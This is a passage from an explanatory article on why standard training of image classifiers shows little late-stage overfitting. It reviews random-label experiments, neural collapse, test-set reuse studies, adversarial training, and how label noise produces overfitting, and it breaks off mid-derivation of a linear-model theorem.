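# Why standard training of image classifiers shows little overfitting

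## What overfitting means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on a *training set* of labelled images until the network's answers agree with the labels. Overfitting is the classic failure of this process, in which the network fits accidental patterns in the training images that do not carry over to new pictures. To detect it, researchers hold back a *test set* of labelled images not used in training and count the network's mistakes on them.

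### How training works

Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. Given an image $x$, it outputs a probability for every class, and its answer is the most probable class. *Classification error* is the share of images for which that answer differs from the label; accuracy is the remaining share. Error moves in jumps, and a tiny adjustment of one weight usually leaves it exactly where it was, so it gives no hint of which way the weights should go. Training therefore lowers a smooth substitute, the *cross-entropy loss*:

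$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = -\log p_y$$

Here $y$ is the image's label and $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. The loss is zero at $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Suppose $p_y$ for a misclassified test image drops from 0.4 to 0.01. The image counts as one mistake before and after, but its loss rises from about 0.9 to 4.6. Average test loss can therefore rise while test error stays the same, so a claim that test performance got worse is ambiguous unless it specifies which measure is meant.

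The usual way to lower the loss, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, is minibatch *stochastic gradient descent*. The procedure picks a small random batch $B$ of training images, computes the direction in which the batch's average loss rises fastest (the gradient, $\nabla_\theta$), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

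The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the length of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. With batches of 128, an epoch on 50,000 images is 391 steps. Most recipes shrink $\eta$ as training goes on, which is called *learning-rate decay*. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained on small images and multiplied $\eta$ by 0.95 after every epoch, which leaves about 0.6% of the starting value after 100 epochs. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) kept $\eta$ constant for long stretches and cut it sharply at epochs 100 and 150.

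Two common additions to training are meant to improve performance on new images. *Weight decay* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each step also pulls the weights a little towards zero. *Data augmentation* randomly crops the training images or shifts their brightness and colour, while keeping their labels, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same pixels twice.

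### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Much of the evidence comes from two image collections. One is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The standard split uses 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that about 800 test images, or 8% of the test set, nearly duplicate another image in the collection. Most classifiers get 99 to 100% of these right, which can inflate a network's test accuracy by a percentage point or so.

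ImageNet is much larger. The version in common use has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the yearly competition it comes from. Researchers usually use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keep the test set for a final check. But the organisers never released the labels of ImageNet's 100,000 test images, so researchers report results on the validation set, and "test error" on ImageNet nearly always means validation error.

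ImageNet also contains some label noise before any experimenter adds more. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15 to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class, although each image has a single official label. The near-synonyms "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes. Judging by a model's predictions, nearly a quarter of the training images labeled "tiger cat" show tigers.

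### Three meanings of overfitting

Researchers use the word for three different observations, and a network can show one without the others.

One meaning of overfitting is a large *generalisation gap*. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) defines this gap as the expected error on fresh examples from the same source minus the error on the training set. In practice, researchers use test error to estimate the expected error. (Zhang and colleagues call the gap "generalization error", a term other writers reserve for the test error itself.) Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes a model with a large gap as overfit. By that measure, a network with zero training error has a gap equal to its test error, so even an excellent one is somewhat overfit unless its test error is also zero.

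*Late-stage overfitting* occurs when test performance gets worse during training while training performance keeps improving. *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025) counts a network as overfit if it was more accurate on the test set after some earlier epoch than after the last one. The invented numbers below describe a network with a wide gap between training and test performance but no late-stage overfitting.

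| Epoch | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 6.0 points |
| 150 | 0.2% | 6.4% | 6.2 points |
| 200 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 6.3 points |

The gap more than triples, but the network at epoch 200 still has the lowest test error in the table, so stopping earlier would have given a worse classifier. If test error in the last row were 8.5%, the final 50 epochs would have raised it by 2.1 points.

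*Early stopping* is the standard remedy for that kind of harm. The experimenter measures error on held-out images after each epoch and either keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest error or ends the run once the error has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. Late-stage overfitting can be measured from the same records as the final test error minus the lowest test error during training. A small difference is weak evidence of overfitting, because the lowest of two hundred fluctuating measurements will be below the last one partly by chance. Rice and colleagues average the final error over the last five epochs, which reduces the noise in that number but not in the lowest error. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who uses the test set to pick the best epoch needs a second, unused test set to measure how much stopping there helped.

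Test error also measures only net change. Between epoch 100 and the end of training, a network might correct its mistakes on 300 of 10,000 test images and start misclassifying 230 others, and its error would fall by 0.7 points. Stern and colleagues call such losses local overfitting and track them separately. These new errors count as late-stage overfitting only if they outnumber the corrections.

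Then there is *tuning to a reused test set*. Researchers choose architectures and settings partly by their test scores, publish the winners, and the next group starts from those. After years of this, a high score may partly reflect selection for those particular test images. To find out how much, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and split the change in error into parts:

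$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The term $L_S - L_D$ is the effect of reusing the old test set, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. The term $L_D - L_{D'}$ is any real difference in difficulty between the two populations. The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is due to chance in drawing the new images, and at the sample sizes Recht and colleagues used, it should seldom exceed about one percentage point.

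Every network was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest networks, which came out of the most tuning, tended to lose less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if reusing the old test set were the cause. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

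In their 2018 study, they checked this more directly by reshuffling the original CIFAR-10 data five times, so that former training images served as the test set, and retraining three networks. Accuracy stayed close to the published figures. One network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the reshuffled test sets, compared with 93.0% on the official one. This evidence doesn't rule out a small inflation in accuracy common to all networks, but it makes it unlikely that test-set reuse explains a flat curve of test error on these datasets.

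From here on, "little overfitting" means little late-stage overfitting, unless a sentence says otherwise.

### Why large networks were expected to overfit

The expectation of overfitting comes from a curve found in most introductions to statistics and machine learning, in which test error plotted against model complexity forms a U. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning. A model that is too simple misses the real pattern and does badly on both training and test data. A model that is too complex can match the training data in many ways, including ways that follow accidental patterns, so its training error keeps falling while its test error climbs. The best choice lies at a "sweet spot" in between. The paper quotes the textbook corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the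 training data".

The usual justification is based on bias and variance. If we draw many training sets from the same source and fit the same kind of model to each, *bias* is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and *variance* is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average. For squared error, the expected test error is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no model could predict. Neal traces the idea of a trade-off back to 1952 and its popularity in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that achieving low bias means accepting high variance. The formula doesn't imply this trade-off, because both terms can fall together. The U-curve also requires the assumption that richer models have higher variance.

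Learning theory seemed to supply that premise. Under its classical bounds, true error is, with high probability, at most the training error plus a term that grows with the model's capacity. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it increases with the number of parameters. In the version of the bound that Neal gives, the added term is already above 3.6 when the VC dimension equals the number of training examples. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound then rules out no test error. Many people still read it as a warning, and Neal cites a textbook that recommends such bounds as a practical guide for comparing models.

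Modern image classifiers looked especially prone to overfitting because they have so many parameters. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for every training image, which makes it *overparameterised*. Belkin and colleagues use a stricter rule of thumb for when a network can interpolate, or fit every training label perfectly. It requires roughly one parameter per training image per class. That is 500,000 for CIFAR-10, which the small Inception network exceeds, and about a billion for ImageNet, which is more than many ImageNet networks have.

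There was little direct evidence for the U-curve in neural networks from the start. Geman and colleagues found clear U-curves on handwritten digits with two older methods, nearest neighbours and kernel regression. Neal points out that in their neural network experiments, variance fell over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of sizes they tried. Geman and colleagues attributed this to convergence problems and to having stopped training early. Belkin and colleagues found that test error can fall a second time once models grow past the size at which they fit the training data perfectly.

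The U-curve concerns model size, while late-stage overfitting concerns the length of training. The two are linked by the idea that longer training lets a network reach more complicated fits, so the number of epochs also controls complexity. Belkin and colleagues accordingly count early stopping among the ways to limit capacity. The textbook Deep Learning with Python applies the U-curve to training time. It says that held-out performance improves, peaks and then declines, and that "You'll see it with any model type and any dataset." For image classifiers, this contradicts Stern and colleagues' statement that in deep learning, overfitting as a function of epochs is "almost never observed".

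### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the network misclassify it. The changed image is an *adversarial example*. Researchers fix a radius $\varepsilon$ and allow only perturbations $\delta$ within it. The most common rule, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$. Rice and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. Another rule, the $\ell_2$ norm, limits the square root of the summed squared changes. *Robust error* is the share of images that the network misclassifies when each may be perturbed within the radius, and *standard error* is the share it misclassifies without perturbation.

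Standard training minimises the loss on the images as they are. *Adversarial training* minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated this as a minimum over a maximum, which for a training set of $n$ images reads:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i), \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

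Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th training image and its label, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss.

No practical method finds the inner maximum exactly for a large network. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) approximates it. It starts from a random perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$ inside the allowed set and repeats the step

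$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_\delta \, \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta^{(t)}), y_i)\right)$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. Clipping then returns any value that has left the allowed range to its edge. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, for instance, a pixel value already raised by $7/255$ would go to $9/255$ and come back to $8/255$.

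The evidence for how close this gets to the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. Robust error measured with PGD is therefore a lower limit, because images whose classification the attack fails to change may still be vulnerable.

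Each training update attacks a batch using the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Ten attack steps add ten gradient computations to each update. Because the perturbations depend on the weights, which keep changing, each epoch uses new versions of the same images, within the same radius and with the same labels. Rice and colleagues named the late-stage overfitting of robust error in this setting *robust overfitting*.

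A large image classifier usually fits its training set almost perfectly under standard training without its test error getting much worse. When the same kind of network is trained adversarially on the same images, its robust test error is lowest partway through training and then rises.

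## Test accuracy when standard training reaches a perfect fit

Enlarging a network that already fits its training set can improve its accuracy on new images, which we would not expect if having too many parameters caused overfitting. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with all images shrunk to 100 pixels. Their networks had a single hidden layer of $H$ units, which gives $H(d+k)$ weights for $d$ inputs and $k$ classes. They trained without weight decay or any other explicit penalty until the training error was zero. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for that, or about 3,500 weights for 50,000 training images. The test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images.

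Larger networks might express the true pattern better, which could hide some overfitting. To rule that out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all their data and then replaced every label with that network's prediction. A network of that size could now express the labelling exactly, so a larger one had no advantage in expressing it. They trained networks on 2,000 of the relabelled images, and test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed for a perfect fit. The same happened after they changed 5% of the labels at random. The experiments used shallow networks and very small images, so they left open whether the deep networks used in practice behave the same way.

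### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues took up deep networks in 2016. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they apply the same small filters across the whole image). They also trained multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. They compared the original data with several altered copies:

- random labels, with a class drawn at random for each training image and then kept fixed throughout training
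- partially corrupted labels, where each label has a probability $p$ of being replaced by a random class
- shuffled pixels, with one rearrangement of the pixels for all training and test images
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image
- Gaussian images, which are pure noise with the same mean and variance as the real images

Zhang and colleagues kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. The networks still fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels or Gaussian noise, and training error started to fall sooner on these than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

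The table below gives test accuracy in per cent. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every run with true labels and at least 99.3% with random ones. Augmentation here means random cropping. A dash means the paper has no result for that combination. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the current batch.

| Network | Augmentation and weight decay | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | Neither | Neither, random labels |
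|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

With neither regulariser, the small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random ones, which is chance level for ten classes. The architecture, number of parameters and training procedure were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the good result by itself, which is a problem for bounds that depend only on a network's capacity. With partially corrupted labels, the networks again fitted all the training data, and their final test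 error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ approached 1. These results compare the ends of separate runs, so they don't show whether any single run had a lower test error earlier in training.

Networks that fit their training data perfectly can also differ widely in test accuracy. With true labels and no regulariser, test accuracy ranged from about 50% for the shallow perceptron to about 86% for Inception, though both reached 100% training accuracy.

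### Switching regularisers on and off

The regularisers made a modest difference on CIFAR-10. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's accuracy by 3.3 points, and cropping alone did slightly better than both. Architecture mattered far more, since Inception with no regulariser beat the best perceptron by 32 points.

Zhang and colleagues trained the full-size Inception V3 on ImageNet with random labels. Without regularisers, the network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million images in 1,000 classes, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing would give. With weight decay and the network's usual dropout, which sets a random subset of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, it still memorised enough labels to reach 91.18% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random labels perfectly,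 but AlexNet failed to converge.

With the true labels, the regularisers mattered more than on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages based only on the network's first choice of class.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Best test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | not given |
| yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 | not given |
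| no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 72.57 |
| no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 | 63.16 |

Removing all three regularisers lowered test accuracy by 18 points, to 59.80%. Restoring augmentation alone recovered 13 of those points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisers help but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason that networks generalise, because accuracy without them is still hundreds of times better than guessing. That seems right as an explanation of why these networks work at all, but 18 points is a large difference for someone choosing how to train one.

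The last column is relevant to late-stage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues saw a potential benefit from early stopping on ImageNet without augmentation, but not on CIFAR-10. With no regulariser, ImageNet test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%, down 3.4 points. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%, down 5.4 points. Choosing the peak by test accuracy inflates it slightly, but the sampling error on 50,000 images is only about 0.2 points, so these two runs are real exceptions to the claim that standard training doesn't overfit late. Neither run used deliberately added wrong labels. Weight decay improved both the peak and the final accuracy but didn't prevent the decline. Training accuracy in the weight-decay run ended at 90.60%, so the decline didn't require a perfect fit.

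The paper gives no peak accuracy for the two runs with augmentation, so it is unclear whether stopping early would have helped them. The run with only augmentation ended at 72.95%, slightly above the peak of the run with only weight decay.

### Training for longer

In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry describe a common practice of lowering the learning rate once validation error stops improving, for fear that further progress on the training set would be overfitting. They found that if they instead kept the high learning rate while validation error was flat and training error was still falling, the next cut in the rate brought a sharp drop in validation error and a better final network.

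Their main numbers come from experiments on batch size. Other researchers had found that networks trained with large batches do worse on new images. Hoffer and colleagues suspected that the real cause was too few updates, because a batch of 4,096 gives 32 times fewer steps per epoch than a batch of 128. They corrected for this in stages. For ResNet-44, a 44-layer network whose layers add their output to their input, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

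| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.83% |
| Batches of 4,096, same number of epochs | 86.10% |
| plus a higher learning rate | 89.30% |
| plus batch normalisation computed over groups of 128 | 90.50% |
| plus 32 times as many epochs | 93.07% |

They did the same for five other combinations of network and dataset. The stretched schedule beat the small-batch result in four of them and fell 0.13 points short in the fifth. The long runs have the same number of updates as the small-batch runs, so they don't test the effect of adding updates to a finished run. But they used each training image 32 times as often, and this repetition didn't visibly harm test accuracy.

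Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tested what happens after the fit is already perfect. They trained three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, trying 10 or 25 learning rates for each pair, for a total of 480 networks. They used weight decay but no augmentation. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, and they compared test accuracy at the first epoch with effectively zero training error to test accuracy at the last. It rose in 18 of the 21 pairs, with a median change of 0.35 points. The three harder datasets with the most familiar names give a less uniform picture:

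| Dataset | Network | At zero training error | At the last epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 87.85 | 88.65 | +0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 88.72 | 89.44 | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 91.14 | 91.19 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 63.03 | 63.85 | +0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 66.19 | 66.21 | +0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.19 | 76.56 | −0.63 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 47.26 | 50.12 | +2.86 |
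| ImageNet | ResNet | 65.41 | 64.45 | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04 | 62.38 | −2.66 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. All three declines are in this table. Two are on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues had also found declines without augmentation. Papyan and colleagues trained on only 600 images per ImageNet class, about half the full set.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 18 gains. For each pair, Papyan and colleagues kept the learning rate that gave the lowest test error at the last epoch, which favours runs with high final accuracy. They also measured the gains from the first epoch with a perfect fit, so accuracy could have peaked before then, fallen, and only partly recovered. Even so, the gains make it hard to argue that training starts to harm test accuracy when training error reaches zero.

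### Neural collapse

The network also keeps changing after it has stopped making training mistakes, because the cross-entropy loss is still above zero. Papyan and colleagues found a regular pattern in these changes and named it *neural collapse*. Write $h(x)$ for the list of numbers that the last hidden layer computes for an image $x$, $\mu_c$ for the average of $h$ over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ for its average over all classes. As training went on, for every training image $x$ of class $c$ and every other class $c'$, the networks moved towards

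$$h(x) \to \mu_c, \qquad \cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\ \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Images of the same class end up at nearly the same point, and the class averages spread out at equal distances and equal angles. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, the widest that every pair can share. The final layer then amounts to choosing the class whose average is nearest.

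Papyan and colleagues argue that this arrangement helps networks classify new images and makes them more robust. For each pair of network and dataset, they took 100 test images and measured the smallest perturbation, relative to the size of the image, that changed the network's answer. The required perturbation typically grew after training error reached zero. This hints that long standard training need not damage robustness, though the attack they used (DeepFool) looks for the nearest misclassified image and doesn't measure robust error at a fixed radius.

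The link between neural collapse and test accuracy is weaker than Papyan and colleagues suggest. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not show this collapse on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance. In Papyan and colleagues' own ImageNet experiments, two of the three networks lost test accuracy as collapse progressed. Neural collapse is therefore a good description of how a network represents its training images after long training, but it doesn't explain why test accuracy stays high.

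### Recent architectures and recipes

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks from 2012 to 2017. In 2025, Stern and colleagues included newer architectures: ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and ViT and MaxViT, which are based on the transformer, first developed for text. They trained on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes), with two optimisers and two learning-rate schedules. Late-stage overfitting was rare when they added no label noise.

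They did find the local overfitting described earlier in every setting. Their measure of it, $F_e$, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at epoch $e$ but gets wrong at the end of training. Three sizes of ConvNeXt had about the same accuracy on ImageNet, but $F_e$ grew with size. So the classical expectation that bigger networks overfit more may be partly right, with gains on other images offsetting the losses. Random changes in predictions between epochs don't seem to explain the losses, because the networks had classified many of the lost images correctly for much of the training.

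Some of the lost accuracy is recoverable. Stern and colleagues averaged the predictions of the final network with those of earlier versions chosen for their high $F_e$. Compared with a ResNet-18 that already used early stopping, this raised accuracy from 78.85% to 79.36% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.30% to 68.33% on TinyImageNet. But averaging almost any set of different networks tends to help. Versions saved at regular intervals gave no gain on CIFAR-100, but they reached 67.41% on TinyImageNet, so choosing versions by $F_e$ added only about 0.9 points there.

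In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) ran a harder test, training networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They trained for 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate, without augmentation or weight decay, and measured test error on cats and dogs only. For small and shallow networks, test error rose late in training, as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every random label, and early stopping brought them no visible benefit.

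The automobiles might be harmless only because they look nothing like the test images, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs. They also tried a more common training recipe with cross-entropy loss, augmentation and a decaying learning rate. The pattern was the same. They hypothesize that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy don't benefit from early stopping even when many labels are random. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Stern and colleagues, who found substantial overfitting on CIFAR-100 with 20 to 40% wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's task, with two classes and 7,000 images, is probably too narrow to support the general claim.

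Early stopping can also do harm by ending a run too soon. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared picking the best saved version after a full run with ending the run after 20 epochs without improvement. They used 26 tabular datasets, plus CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, on which they trained a ResNet-50 without augmentation. After a full run, picking by validation accuracy (or whatever measure the final test used) often did as well as or better than picking by validation loss. When the same measure also decided when to stop, it could do considerably worse. This fits Hoffer and colleagues' finding that validation accuracy may plateau before improving further.

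### Checking the accuracies on new test images

Test-set reuse could have inflated the accuracies in this section, which is what Recht and colleagues built their new test sets to detect. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers labelled them by the original instructions. For ImageNet they took 10,000 photographs from the website Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check them. The drops in accuracy were as follows, in per cent:

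| Dataset | Method | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

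Random features and Fisher vectors, older methods that don't train a deep network, lost about as much accuracy as the deep networks or more. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to networks that fit their training set perfectly. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs, which supports their view that the new images were harder. They tested finished networks, so their figures don't show how accuracy changed during training.

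Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the extra difficulty of the new ImageNet photographs to how they were matched to the old ones. The matching relied on how often workers agreed that a photograph showed its labelled class. With only a few workers per photograph, this measure is noisy, so two sets that match on it can still differ in their true rates of agreement. After measuring agreement again and correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. On that estimate, reuse of the old test set could account for about 3.6 points of ImageNet accuracy, or less if the new photographs are harder in some other way.

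## When standard training does overfit

Wrong labels are the most dependable way to make standard training overfit late. A network whose test accuracy climbs steadily on CIFAR-10 will often peak and then get worse if an experimenter corrupts some of the training labels and changes nothing else. An explanation of why test accuracy usually doesn't fall late in training therefore has to say why correct labels matter so much. It also has to account for network size and training length, which affect how much accuracy the network loses and whether it recovers.

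### ImageNet with five times the usual training

In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) start from a contrast between two datasets. They count overfitting as benign if validation performance does not drop while the network fits more of its training set. Theorists usually set a stricter condition, that test error approaches the best possible value as the training set grows, but nobody can check that on a dataset of fixed size.

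Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. It fitted the training set perfectly, and its validation loss showed no harmful rise. They also trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. Its validation loss fell until partway through training, then rose as the network continued to fit the training images. The recipe didn't change suddenly after the standard part of the run, which ended at a learning rate of 0.001. The remaining 410 epochs lowered the rate slowly from there.

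The ImageNet result comes from a loss curve, and loss can rise while error stays flat. Wen and colleagues write that the best model appears in the middle of training, which is true when models are judged by loss but doesn't show whether accuracy fell. The runs without augmentation by Zhang and colleagues and by Papyan and colleagues are better evidence of falling accuracy on ImageNet, because they lost between 1 and 5.4 percentage points.

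Wen and colleagues suspected that two differences between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mattered. ImageNet has many wrong or ambiguous labels, and it gives the network fewer parameters per training image. A ResNet has roughly ten million parameters, which is about 200 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images but fewer than ten for each of ImageNet's more than one million.

### Flipped labels and wider networks

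To test the role of labels, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60% of the CIFAR-10 training labels. They trained a ResNet18 on each version for 200 epochs, with weight decay and a smoothly falling learning rate. In every run, validation accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, so stopping early would have given a better classifier. The drop was steeper when more labels were flipped.

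They then fixed the share of flipped labels at 20% and varied the width of another network, WideResNet16, from its basic width to four times that, running each width four times. The best accuracy during training hardly depended on width, but the final accuracy rose with width, fastest among the narrowest networks. Wider networks therefore lost less of their peak accuracy by the end of training.

This may explain part of the disagreement with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whose large, deep networks gained nothing from early stopping. Their training set was small, so those networks had far more parameters per image. But this ratio can't be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues' ResNet18 had about 200 parameters per image, a very large surplus, and still overfitted badly once they flipped some labels.

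### Why fitting wrong labels costs accuracy in a linear model

Wen and colleagues proved a theorem about a much simpler problem in which the same contrast appears. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of $p$ numbers,

$$x = y\mu + \epsilon$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed signal that reveals the class and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. This is a *Gaussian mixture*, two round clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Each of the $n$ training labels is wrong with probability $\rho$. The classifier has one weight per coordinate and answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$. Wen and colleagues keep the ratio $r = p/n$ fixed at some value above 1, so parameters grow only in proportion to examples, and they require the signal to be strong compared with the noise.

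With stochastic gradient descent on a two-class version of the cross-entropy loss, the direction of $w$ approaches the *max-margin* solution. This is the shortest $w$ for which $\tilde y_i \, (w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$ on every training example, where $\tilde y_i$ is the label given in training. The theorem then has three parts, each holding with high probability and each measuring error against true labels:

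- Without label noise, the error of the max-margin classifier shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.
- With label noise, its error stays above a positive floor however large $n$ becomes.
- With label noise and a small enough learning rate, some classifier reached during the first pass through the data has an error that shrinks towards zero.

The floor comes from what the classifier must do to fit a flipped example. Its error on new inputs is exactly

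$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu \cdot w}{\sigma \|w\|}\right)$$

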